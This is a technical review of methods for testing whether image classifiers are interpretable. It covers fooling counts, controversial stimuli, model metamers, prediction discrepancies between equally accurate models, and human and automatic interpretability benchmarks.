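Each model must accept its own class and reject the other's. This rules out the guacamole problem, because a picture containing both objects would prove both models wrong. At least one model is always wrong about a controversial stimulus, and the search doesn't require knowing which. Golan and colleagues therefore regard adversarial examples as a special case in which the second "model" is the ground truth. An adversarial example that misleads two models in the same way isn't controversial between them.

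They ran two experiments with people:

| | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 9 | 7 |
| Controversial images shown to each person | 720 | 420 |
| Ordinary test images shown to each person | 100 | 60 |
| People | 30 | 60, in two groups with different controversial images |

People rated the probability that each of the ten classes was present in each image, on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%. They could rate several classes high or rate all ten at zero. An image that looked like nothing could therefore count against both models, whereas a forced choice would have made people choose a class anyway. A model's score was the correlation between its probabilities and a person's ratings, averaged over all the people. The ratings were not combined by vote, so disagreements between people stayed in the data.

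The model that best predicted people's answers for digits was Analysis by Synthesis, which has a separate network for each digit that learns what images of that digit look like. For CIFAR-10, it was a Joint Energy Model, which learns both to classify the photographs and to estimate how likely an image is to be a real photograph. Ordinary networks, which learn only to assign labels, did worse. No model predicted people's answers as well as the average answers of other people did.

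Golan and colleagues generated images to make two ordinary networks disagree, and these images usually looked meaningless to people. For example, one network would confidently classify an image as a 7 and the other would confidently classify it as a 3, but people saw neither digit. This happened even with a network whose training included a variety of images without digits.

A search for disagreement would probably have found many unreadable images to which the Oslo networks gave conflicting labels with high confidence. Their low fooling count, 11% on the first set, therefore doesn't mean that networks rarely disagree on unreadable images.

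Which model best predicts people's ratings also depends on the choice of images. On ordinary digits, Analysis by Synthesis predicted the ratings less well than the ordinary networks did. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, the best model was a version of VGG-16 first trained on ImageNet. On the controversial CIFAR-10 images alone, the Joint Energy Model had no significant lead over networks trained to resist adversarial changes, and its overall lead depended on combining the two kinds of image.

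Golan and colleagues mention two more limitations. They tested a single trained copy of each model, so some of the differences may be due to chance in training. The method also takes much more computation when there are many classes. For the ten digits, there are 90 ways to assign two different classes to two models, and 36 pairs of models, which makes 3,240 searches. With 1,000 classes, a single pair of models would need 999,000 searches, so researchers would have to run only a sample of them.

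### Metamers and recognition by other models

MAD and controversial stimuli still need people to judge the images. If a group of networks could predict people's answers, a researcher could use the networks as a cheap substitute. The most direct evidence is in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023).

A model metamer is an artificial input that produces nearly the same internal response in a model as a natural image or sound. The researchers choose a stage of the network, record its response *A* to a photograph, and start a new image from noise. They then adjust the new image so that its response *A′* comes as close as possible to *A*, by minimising

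$$\frac{\|A - A'\|}{\|A\|}$$

This search tries to match every value in a whole stage, whereas activation maximisation raises one output. Each stage uses only the previous stage's output, so a good match at one stage carries through to the label. After the search, which doesn't select for disagreement, Feather and colleagues measured whether people and other models gave the metamer the same label as the original.

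They kept a metamer only if the model gave it the same label as the original and responded to the two far more similarly than to random pairs of natural images. They used 400 photographs from 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and knife. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and picked one of 16 icons. About 20 people took part in each experiment.

Metamers from early stages looked much like the original photographs, and people recognised them easily. Metamers from the last stages mostly looked like noise, and recognition fell almost to chance, which is 6.25% with 16 categories. This happened with all ten standard vision models tested. In a similar experiment with speech, people had to pick the middle word of a two-second clip from 793 possibilities, and late-stage metamers sounded like noise.

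Under the panel definition, the generating model is the reference classifier, and a person who recognises the metamer gives the same label as the model. If average recognition is exactly at chance, at least half of the people can agree with the model on at most 12.5% of the images, so at least 87.5% would be fooling examples for people. Feather and colleagues also found no reliable pattern in people's answers to the late-stage metamers, so there is no sign that a particular wrong answer consistently corresponds to a particular label.

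Feather and colleagues took each model in turn as the generator and showed its metamers to all the others, up to 29 for images. The other models generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet50. The team also reports that the other models' average recognition correlated strongly with people's, both for metamers from 219 stages of vision models and for those from 144 stages of hearing models.

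This is encouraging for machine panels, but the evidence has two weaknesses. Some of the correlation must come from the easy contrast between early metamers, which nearly everyone recognises, and late ones, which hardly anyone does. Each data point is also an average over many images, so a panel could predict that people will recognise 30% of a set without predicting which 30%. The panel definition applies to individual images.

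In other experiments, by contrast, a panel of machines would have been a very poor substitute for people. In the Oslo experiment, 81% of the first set were fooling examples for people and 11% for networks. Dujmović and colleagues found images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label, while people mostly chose a different one.

The results are consistent if people can fail to recognise an image for two different reasons. Feather and colleagues conclude that their metamers mostly reflect quirks of the model that produced them, in which case other networks should fail to recognise them too. But an image can also contain patterns that many networks use and people don't, such as those Ilyas and colleagues studied, and then only people fail. So if a varied panel of networks can't recognise an image made for another network, people probably can't either, but if the panel can recognise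 it, we learn little about whether people can.

Feather and colleagues propose using other models to screen for metamers that people won't recognise, which seems sensible. It would save time, as long as people still checked the images that the models accepted.

People might have quirks of their own. Researchers can't compute a human metamer in the same way, because the search needs access to the system's internal responses. *MAME* uses people's perceptual feedback to explore metamers instead. Feather and colleagues doubt that such quirks are unavoidable, because some changes to a network's design or training made its metamers easier for people and other models to recognise.

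### Equally accurate classifiers that disagree

Classifiers can disagree on ordinary inputs, even without a deliberate search for disagreement. Renard, Laugel and Detyniecki (2021), in *Understanding Prediction Discrepancies in Machine Learning Classifiers*, trained groups of classifiers on ordinary tables of data. Within each group, performance differed by less than 5%, but the classifiers disagreed on 10.64% to 28.81% of the test cases, depending on the dataset.

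They call a group of classifiers an ε-comparable pool if no two members' error rates differ by more than ε. The pool's discrepancy is the region of inputs on which at least two members give different labels:

$$\mathcal{D} = \{x \in X \mid \exists f_i, f_j \text{ in the pool with } f_i(x) \neq f_j(x)\}$$

An input falls in this region if even one member dissents, so adding members can only enlarge it. Suppose there are two classes and ten classifiers, each of which independently departs from the usual answer on 2% of inputs. At least one classifier then departs from it on 18.3% of inputs. But if one of the ten is the reference classifier and the other nine are the panel, only about 2% of inputs are fooling examples, and on nearly all of these the reference classifier departs from the usual answer. A pool's discrepancy is useful for finding decisions that depend on which model the developer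 chose, but it doesn't measure how isolated any one classifier is.

Renard and colleagues developed a program, DIG, to find where models disagree. It draws lines between neighbouring training examples that get different labels or that the models already disagree about. It then repeatedly halves the lines to locate where the disagreement begins and ends. For loan applications, DIG might show that similar models disagree about applicants aged 38 to 40. The developer can then collect more data for that range or review those applications by hand, without deciding which model is right.

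On five datasets, 83% to 97% of the length of DIG's intervals lay in regions where the classifiers really disagreed. DIG was less reliable at identifying whether the classifiers disagreed on a new case. Its F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.45 to 0.97. In Boston house-price data, one cluster of disagreements was in areas with high crime rates, where there were few training examples.

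Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, turn the search around. They keep the inputs fixed and look for the classifier that disagrees most with a baseline $h_0$, provided that its error rate stays below that of $h_0$ plus ε:

$$\max_{h} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{R}(h) < \hat{R}(h_0) + \varepsilon$$

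Here $\hat{R}$ is the error rate on the training data. Suppose that the baseline $h_0$ gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong in a two-class task, and that ε is 0.01. A competing classifier can then make up to 109 mistakes. If it makes all of them on cases the baseline gets right, the two classifiers disagree on 209 cases, or 20.9%, although their accuracy is almost the same. The real maximum may be lower, because the available type of classifier may be unable to make exactly those mistakes.

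The maximum is also the highest fooling count that a one-member panel could produce on those cases while meeting the same accuracy requirement. The fooling count for one panel doesn't show how much higher the count might be with an equally good replacement.

### How the notions compare

The panel definition is the only one of these notions that uses a majority of classifiers to decide whether an input qualifies.

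| Notion | Reference classifier | Role of the majority | Need for human labels | What is ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling example for a panel | One, *h* | Decides whether the input counts | Only if people are on the panel | Nothing, but counts can be compared |
| DeepXplore | None fixed; the program picks a network at random for each search | Supplies labels for retraining | None for the search | Nothing |
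| Maximum discrepancy competition | None; classifiers compete in pairs | Settles differences between the human judges | Yes, for the selected photographs | Classifiers, by accuracy in the contests |
| Controversial stimulus | None; two models have equal status | None | Yes, ratings of the finished images | Models, by how well they predict people's ratings |
| Model metamer | The model that the metamer was made for | None; recognition is an average | Yes, to measure human recognition | Models and their stages, by how recognisable their metamers are |
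| Discrepancy of a pool | None | None; one dissenter is enough | Only to check that accuracies are similar | Nothing |
| Discrepancy from a baseline | One, $h_0$ | None; only the most different competitor matters | Only to measure accuracy | Nothing |

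## What a fooling count says about interpretability

Nikolaidis and colleagues reported their counts under the heading "Difficulty of Interpretation", by which they mean the panel's difficulty in identifying the reference classifier's decisions. A reader could easily go further and treat the count as a property of the classifier, so that a network with a low count would be one that people can understand. The preprint doesn't claim this, but the argument would go like this:

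1. Visualisations show what a classifier has learned for a class.
2. If a panel gives the visualisations the same labels as the classifier, the panel can read what the classifier has learned.
3. So, of two classifiers, the one with the lower fooling count is more interpretable to that panel.

Researchers don't agree on how to measure interpretability. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) says an explanation should accurately reflect the model and be useful to people. Premise 1 depends on visualisations being accurate in this sense. Premise 2 is about usefulness, because under it, a matching label counts as a sign that the panel has learned something about the classifier.

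The 2019 experiment couldn't test the conclusion because it varied the panel and the images but used only one reference network. The counts on the first set, 11% for networks and 81% for people, show how well each panel could read that network's images, but not whether another network would have been easier to read.

### How to rank two classifiers

To rank classifiers A and B, a researcher would use each in turn as the reference classifier and keep everything else the same: the generator, the confidence threshold, the panel, the number of images per class, the question and the list of labels. A and B should also be trained on the same photographs and have similar accuracy, because differences in either might affect the count.

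Using the same confidence threshold for two classifiers doesn't guarantee that their fooling counts are comparable. Suppose B is a copy of A that doubles every class score. The two give every image the same label, so a person who understands one understands the other. But confidence depends on the size of the scores. If the nine other classes have equal scores, A's frog score has to be 6.8 higher than theirs to reach a confidence of 0.99. For B, the search can stop at an image where A's lead is only 3.4 and A's confidence is 0.77. The two searches would therefore collect different images, and the fooling counts could differ even though the classifiers always agree.

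To solve this, the search could continue until the frog score is at least as high as that of the highest-scoring real photograph, which would stop A and B at the same point. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used a similar rule to make visualisations for units inside several networks.

Zimmermann and colleagues also found that the same generator settings can favour one model over another. Earlier researchers had used only GoogLeNet to tune the number of search steps and the strength of a term that makes the images varied. These values didn't suit other models, and the best values sometimes differed even between two units in the same layer. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore used one fixed procedure to choose the settings for each unit. A fair ranking by fooling count would need the same kind of procedure.

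The choice of panel matters most if its members are networks, because a panel of A's close relatives would tend to give A the lower count even if people found B easier to read. A panel of people avoids this problem, but they should see the images from A and B mixed in random order, so that practice helps both equally.

The ranking would also need more images than the 2019 study had. If two classifiers' true counts were 70% and 80%, about 290 images per classifier would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Zimmermann and colleagues considered a difference of 10 percentage points large enough to matter in practice, and chose 84 units per model and 30 people per unit to detect it. To compare two designs rather than two trained networks, a researcher would also need several copies of each design, trained from different starting weights.

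### Whether visualisations show what a classifier has learned

The best argument for premise 1 is that the search depends only on the classifier. Photographs that strongly activate a feather detector usually show whole birds, so a person can't tell whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks or blue sky. A visualisation should contain only what raises the unit's response. Nikolaidis and colleagues likewise expected their images to contain mainly the features that matter for the target class.

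In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network processes visualisations the same way it processes photographs. They used the output units of Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet) because it's clear what each one should detect. If a visualisation for "cat" shows what the network looks for in cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as a photograph of a cat does.

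They chose ten ImageNet classes at random, made ten visualisations for each, and took photographs that the network labelled correctly. For each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations that two images produced. This was done for three kinds of pair: two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a visualisation with a photograph of its own class. If the average correlations are $s_{\text{same}}$, $s_{\text{diff}}$ and $s_{\text{vis}}$, the normalised similarity is

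$$\frac{s_{\text{vis}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}$$

The score is 1 if a cat visualisation resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them only as much as an aeroplane photograph does. For example, if cat photographs have a correlation of 0.50 with each other, 0.30 with aeroplane photographs and 0.32 with the visualisation, the score is (0.32 − 0.30)/(0.50 − 0.30), or 0.1.

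The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the visualisations don't explain how the network processes natural images.

The researchers checked whether any unusual image might fail this test by replacing the photographs in the two baselines with pictures from other datasets, including NINCO, which contains none of the ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, same-class pictures from NINCO still activated the network much more similarly to each other than visualisations did to photographs. An ordinary change of dataset therefore doesn't explain the result. The visualisations may still be much stranger than anything in NINCO, but that would hardly make them a better guide to photographs.

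Nobody appears to have run this test on the Oslo images, which came from a different kind of search on a smaller network. The second set would be especially likely to do badly in the later layers, because its search was designed to move the images away from photographs in the layer just before the output.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on what visualisations can guarantee. They treat a unit as a function *f* that gives each image a number between 0 and 1. An ideal visualisation method provides the image with the highest response, the image with the lowest, and the two values, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. A person then tries to predict the unit's response to every other image. Always guessing the midpoint gives an error of at most

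$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

According to the theorem, no way of reading the two images can guarantee a smaller maximum error, even if the person knows that *f* is a neural network. For any such function, there is another function with the same two images and values for which the person's prediction is off by at least that much. For example, two frog detectors could have the same best and worst images while one responds strongly to nearly every photograph and the other to almost none.

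A second theorem shows that visualisations can't even guarantee that a person will correctly judge whether a new image's response is closer to the maximum or the minimum. This weaker guarantee is possible if the person knows that *f* changes slowly enough between images. Exact prediction is possible for very simple functions, such as a straight line with a single input.

These are worst-case results. Training may rarely produce the misleading functions, and Geirhos and colleagues say that nobody knows how often it does. In earlier experiments, people who saw visualisations did better than chance at predicting which of two photographs would activate a unit. The theorem allows this, because a person's guesses can happen to suit a particular unit. There is weak evidence that simpler units are easier to interpret. Among 84 units, people did better on those where the first steps of the search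 followed a straighter path (a rank correlation of magnitude 0.36), but a measure of the whole path showed no relationship.

The Oslo students are a better reply, because the best of them learned to label real digits from visualisations alone. The images must therefore have contained a lot of information that applies to natural inputs. But this took 60,000 images and a student with the teacher's design, and handwritten digits are much simpler than photographs. Premise 1 therefore holds in a weaker form. A large and varied set of visualisations can contain much of what a classifier has learned, but a single picture may not show how the classifier recognises a photograph.

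The premise also depends on the developer being honest. Geirhos and colleagues found that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations misleading while barely changing its behaviour on photographs.

### Whether a matching label shows understanding

Suppose a network has been trained on images of cows only on grass and has learned to label any image with enough grass "cow". Its visualisation shows a realistic cow in a field. The whole panel labels the picture "cow", so it isn't a fooling example, but it would still mislead people about what the network detects. Geirhos and colleagues say their own test wouldn't catch such a picture, because it would activate the network much as a photograph does.

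A better test is whether the picture helps people predict what the network will do next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines an explanation's usefulness as people's success rate at predicting the model's behaviour on new inputs after seeing the explanation, minus their success rate without it. In the cow example, suppose the new inputs are five cows on grass and five on a beach. People expect the network to label all ten "cow" and are right about five, both with and without the visualisation. The explanation's usefulness is therefore zero, although the panel matched the network's label perfectly.

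A useful test of whether a person can predict a network's labels on new inputs would need many photographs that the network gets wrong. The Oslo reference network labels 86.72% of test photographs correctly, so a person who always named the true class would predict its label 86.72% of the time without knowing anything about the network.

Even good predictions may not identify the cause of a decision. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) requires that people can understand an explanation, test it in controlled experiments, and use it to change the model's behaviour precisely. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a feature may respond to a consistent set of pictures without influencing the model's output. For the cow network, an experimenter could replace the grass with sand and see whether the label changes,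 but a fooling count doesn't involve such an experiment.

Supporters of premise 2 could reply that matching the label is only a minimum requirement, since a person who can't tell that an image is meant to be a frog can hardly explain why the network calls it one. This is usually reasonable, but someone might correctly notice, without thinking of a frog, that the network responds to mottled green skin. The panel definition would count that person as disagreeing.

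Another objection concerns the generator's image prior, the built-in or learned information it has about what natural images look like. If the generator can produce little except realistic pictures, the panel may recognise a frog because the prior supplied the frog's appearance. A stronger prior could then lower the fooling count without any change to the classifier.

The Oslo data show how large this effect could be. With the same five people and the same reference network, the fooling count was 81% on images made without a prior and 9% on real photographs, which are as natural as images can be.

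Using the same prior for every classifier makes the comparison fairer, but the prior may suit one classifier better than another, or make all the images so readable that the counts hardly differ. A researcher could rank the classifiers once with a weak prior and once with a strong one, and check whether the order stays the same.

It is also hard to choose a prior that suits tests of both premises. Without a prior, any readability has to come from the classifier, but the images may be so unlike photographs that we learn little from them about how it handles photographs. A strong prior keeps the images closer to photographs, but some of the readability then comes from the generator. Nikolaidis and colleagues used no prior, which was a good choice for testing premise 2 but a poor one for premise 1.

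Premise 2 does not hold in general. A matching label can be useful evidence that the panel recognised something, provided the generator didn't supply it, but the match isn't enough to show that the panel understands the classifier.

### Readable images from robust classifiers

The best evidence for using visualisations to compare classifiers comes from adversarial training, in which a network trains on correctly labelled images that have been altered to mislead it. This makes the network robust, so small changes to an image rarely change the label the network gives it. In 2019, Engstrom, Santurkar and colleagues argued that robust networks also produce better visualisations.

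Images made by gradient ascent on a robust network are plausibly easier to read because the network responds much less to tiny changes that look like noise to people. Such changes can raise an ordinary network's frog score a lot, so gradient ascent tends to make them. On a robust network, it has to change the picture in larger, more visible ways. If so, the readability comes from what the classifier has learned, not from a prior.

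In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues tested a robust and an ordinary version of ResNet-50. Participants saw visualisations for a unit and had to pick which of two photographs activated it strongly. They did significantly better with the robust network's visualisations than with the ordinary network's. They also did better with the robust network's visualisations than with any other model's, except GoogLeNet's.

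This study's setup is close to what a fooling-count ranking needs, because the two networks share a design and the researchers made the images with the same procedure. It also answers part of the objection to premise 2, since people had to predict responses to photographs, not just name the pictures.

But real photographs were far more helpful than visualisations for every model, including the robust one. When the explanations were photographs, most differences between the models weren't statistically significant. The robust network's clear advantage therefore applies only to visualisations, and may not mean that the network is easier to understand in general.

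A robust ResNet-50's visualisations also don't look like photographs. Geirhos and colleagues had trained a small network to distinguish photographs from Inception-V1's visualisations, and it was still right 99.19% of the time when they tried it on the robust ResNet-50's. People can recognise what an image shows even if it doesn't look natural, as they do with cartoons.

An unreadable image may accurately show what a network has learned. Ilyas and colleagues found that ordinary networks can classify photographs using patterns that people don't notice. If a network relies on such patterns, an accurate visualisation should be hard to read, and a prior that makes it look like a frog would hide some of those patterns. Adversarial training changes the network itself, so readable images from an adversarially trained network are better evidence of interpretability than those obtained with a stronger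 prior.

### Rankings from direct tests with people

The experiment with the robust network was part of a larger comparison of nine ImageNet models. In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. The images were either photographs or visualisations. Participants then chose which of two new photographs strongly activated the unit, so guessing would be right half of the time.

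People chose correctly about 80% of the time for all the models when the explanations were photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues found no benefit from larger models or more training data. None of the models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest, and two newer designs, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, scored lower. Interpretability tended to fall as accuracy rose when the explanations were visualisations.

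The 80% accuracy depends on easy questions, because the two test photographs came from the extremes of the unit's responses. When the researchers drew them from around the 99th percentile instead of the very top (and likewise at the low end), people did much worse, and with visualisations their accuracy fell almost to chance. People who can recognise the images that activate a unit most strongly may therefore know little about its response to slightly less extreme ones. A fooling count has the same limitation, because the search collects only images that the classifier labels with very high confidence.

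Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another problem with the two-photograph test. They replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what activates it. People should then have done no better than chance, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, because they could still use the weakly activating examples to rule out the wrong answer.

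In the 2023 results, ResNet-50 had beaten ViT-B/32 by 83% to 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract each model's own baseline and find that the order reverses, with ViT-B/32 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 only 23. But dividing each gain by the largest possible gain, as Cohen's kappa does, makes the models almost equal:

$$\frac{83-60}{100-60} = 0.575 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{80-53.6}{100-53.6} = 0.569$$

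The control shows convincingly that the baselines differ, but not which model is easier to interpret.

Fooling counts could have a similar problem. If classifier A's images for "ship" were all blue, people might choose "ship" because of the colour alone. A researcher could measure this by shuffling the pixels of each image, which keeps the colours but removes the shapes, and asking another group of people to label the shuffled images.

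Colin and colleagues designed two tests that don't involve choosing between two answers. They also tested features instead of single units, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. To find the features, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list in which only a few values are non-zero. Ideally, each entry stands for one concept.

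Participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, and maps showing where it responded in each. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph. Others described the feature in their own words, and the researchers measured how similar the descriptions were. The study compared six vision transformers and used 13,400 responses from 377 people.

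| Model | Locating the feature (chance is 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The supervised models were trained on labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, general-purpose networks that developers adapt to many tasks. All four did worse than ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, and differences in performance on other tasks didn't explain the gap. Features that responded in a small part of the image were easier to interpret.

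People were most confident about DINOv2, although they were worst at locating its features and agreed least about what those features showed. A panel's impression that it understands a classifier therefore can't replace a test. Matching labels on visualisations is better than asking for an impression, but predicting where a feature will appear in a new photograph is better still, because it tests knowledge beyond the explanation.

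### Machines in place of human judges

Testing people is expensive, and Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing every unit in GoogLeNet would cost around $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program that estimates how similar two images look to people. Their score for a trial is the estimated probability of choosing the right photograph:

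$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(\Delta_+ - \Delta_-)\big)$$

Here $\Delta_+$ is how much more the strongly activating photograph resembles the strongly activating examples than the weakly activating ones, and $\Delta_-$ is the same difference for the other photograph. The function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and α adjusts how close the score gets to either end. The researchers set α using 5% of the units that people had already rated, then averaged *p* over 20 trials per unit.

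The score reproduced the human ranking of the nine models with a rank correlation of 0.94. For single units the correlation was 0.80, close to the 0.82 maximum the researchers estimated given the noise in people's answers. The researchers also used the score to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks, and 236 new participants did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones. Across 835 models, more accurate classifiers tended to have less interpretable units.

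Not every machine panel can replace people. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) compared automatic measures with human ones and found that the automatic ones didn't reflect what matters to people. DreamSim has an advantage because its developers adjusted it to match human judgements of similarity. The networks on the Oslo panel had learned only to label photographs, and their count was a very poor guide to the people's count.

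An automatic score can also have the same faults as the human test it imitates. DreamSim compares photographs with the weakly activating examples too, so it can benefit from ruling out the wrong answer, as people did in Colin and colleagues' control. Its high correlation with the human scores can't reveal a weakness that both share. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) instead measures, for instance, how clear the common theme of a feature's examples is and whether they mix several themes. It also checks these measures against human perception in user studies.

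None of these studies calculated fooling counts, so we don't know whether a ranking by fooling count would match any of the others. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues found no general tendency for the units people understood best from photographs to be the ones they understood best from visualisations. A fooling count uses only visualisations, so it is less likely to agree with the other rankings.

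The argument's conclusion is now easier to test directly. The 2023 study left vision transformers out of the visualisation condition because the researchers knew of no method they could justify, but by 2026 Colin and colleagues could make synthetic images for all six vision transformers in their study. A researcher could calculate several classifiers' fooling counts with one group of people, then measure how well another group predicts the same classifiers' mistakes on new photographs. If the classifiers with lower counts were also easier to predict, the count would be a quick and useful measure of interpretability. Without that evidence, a lower count means only that the panel can more often name the class of the images that a particular search finds.
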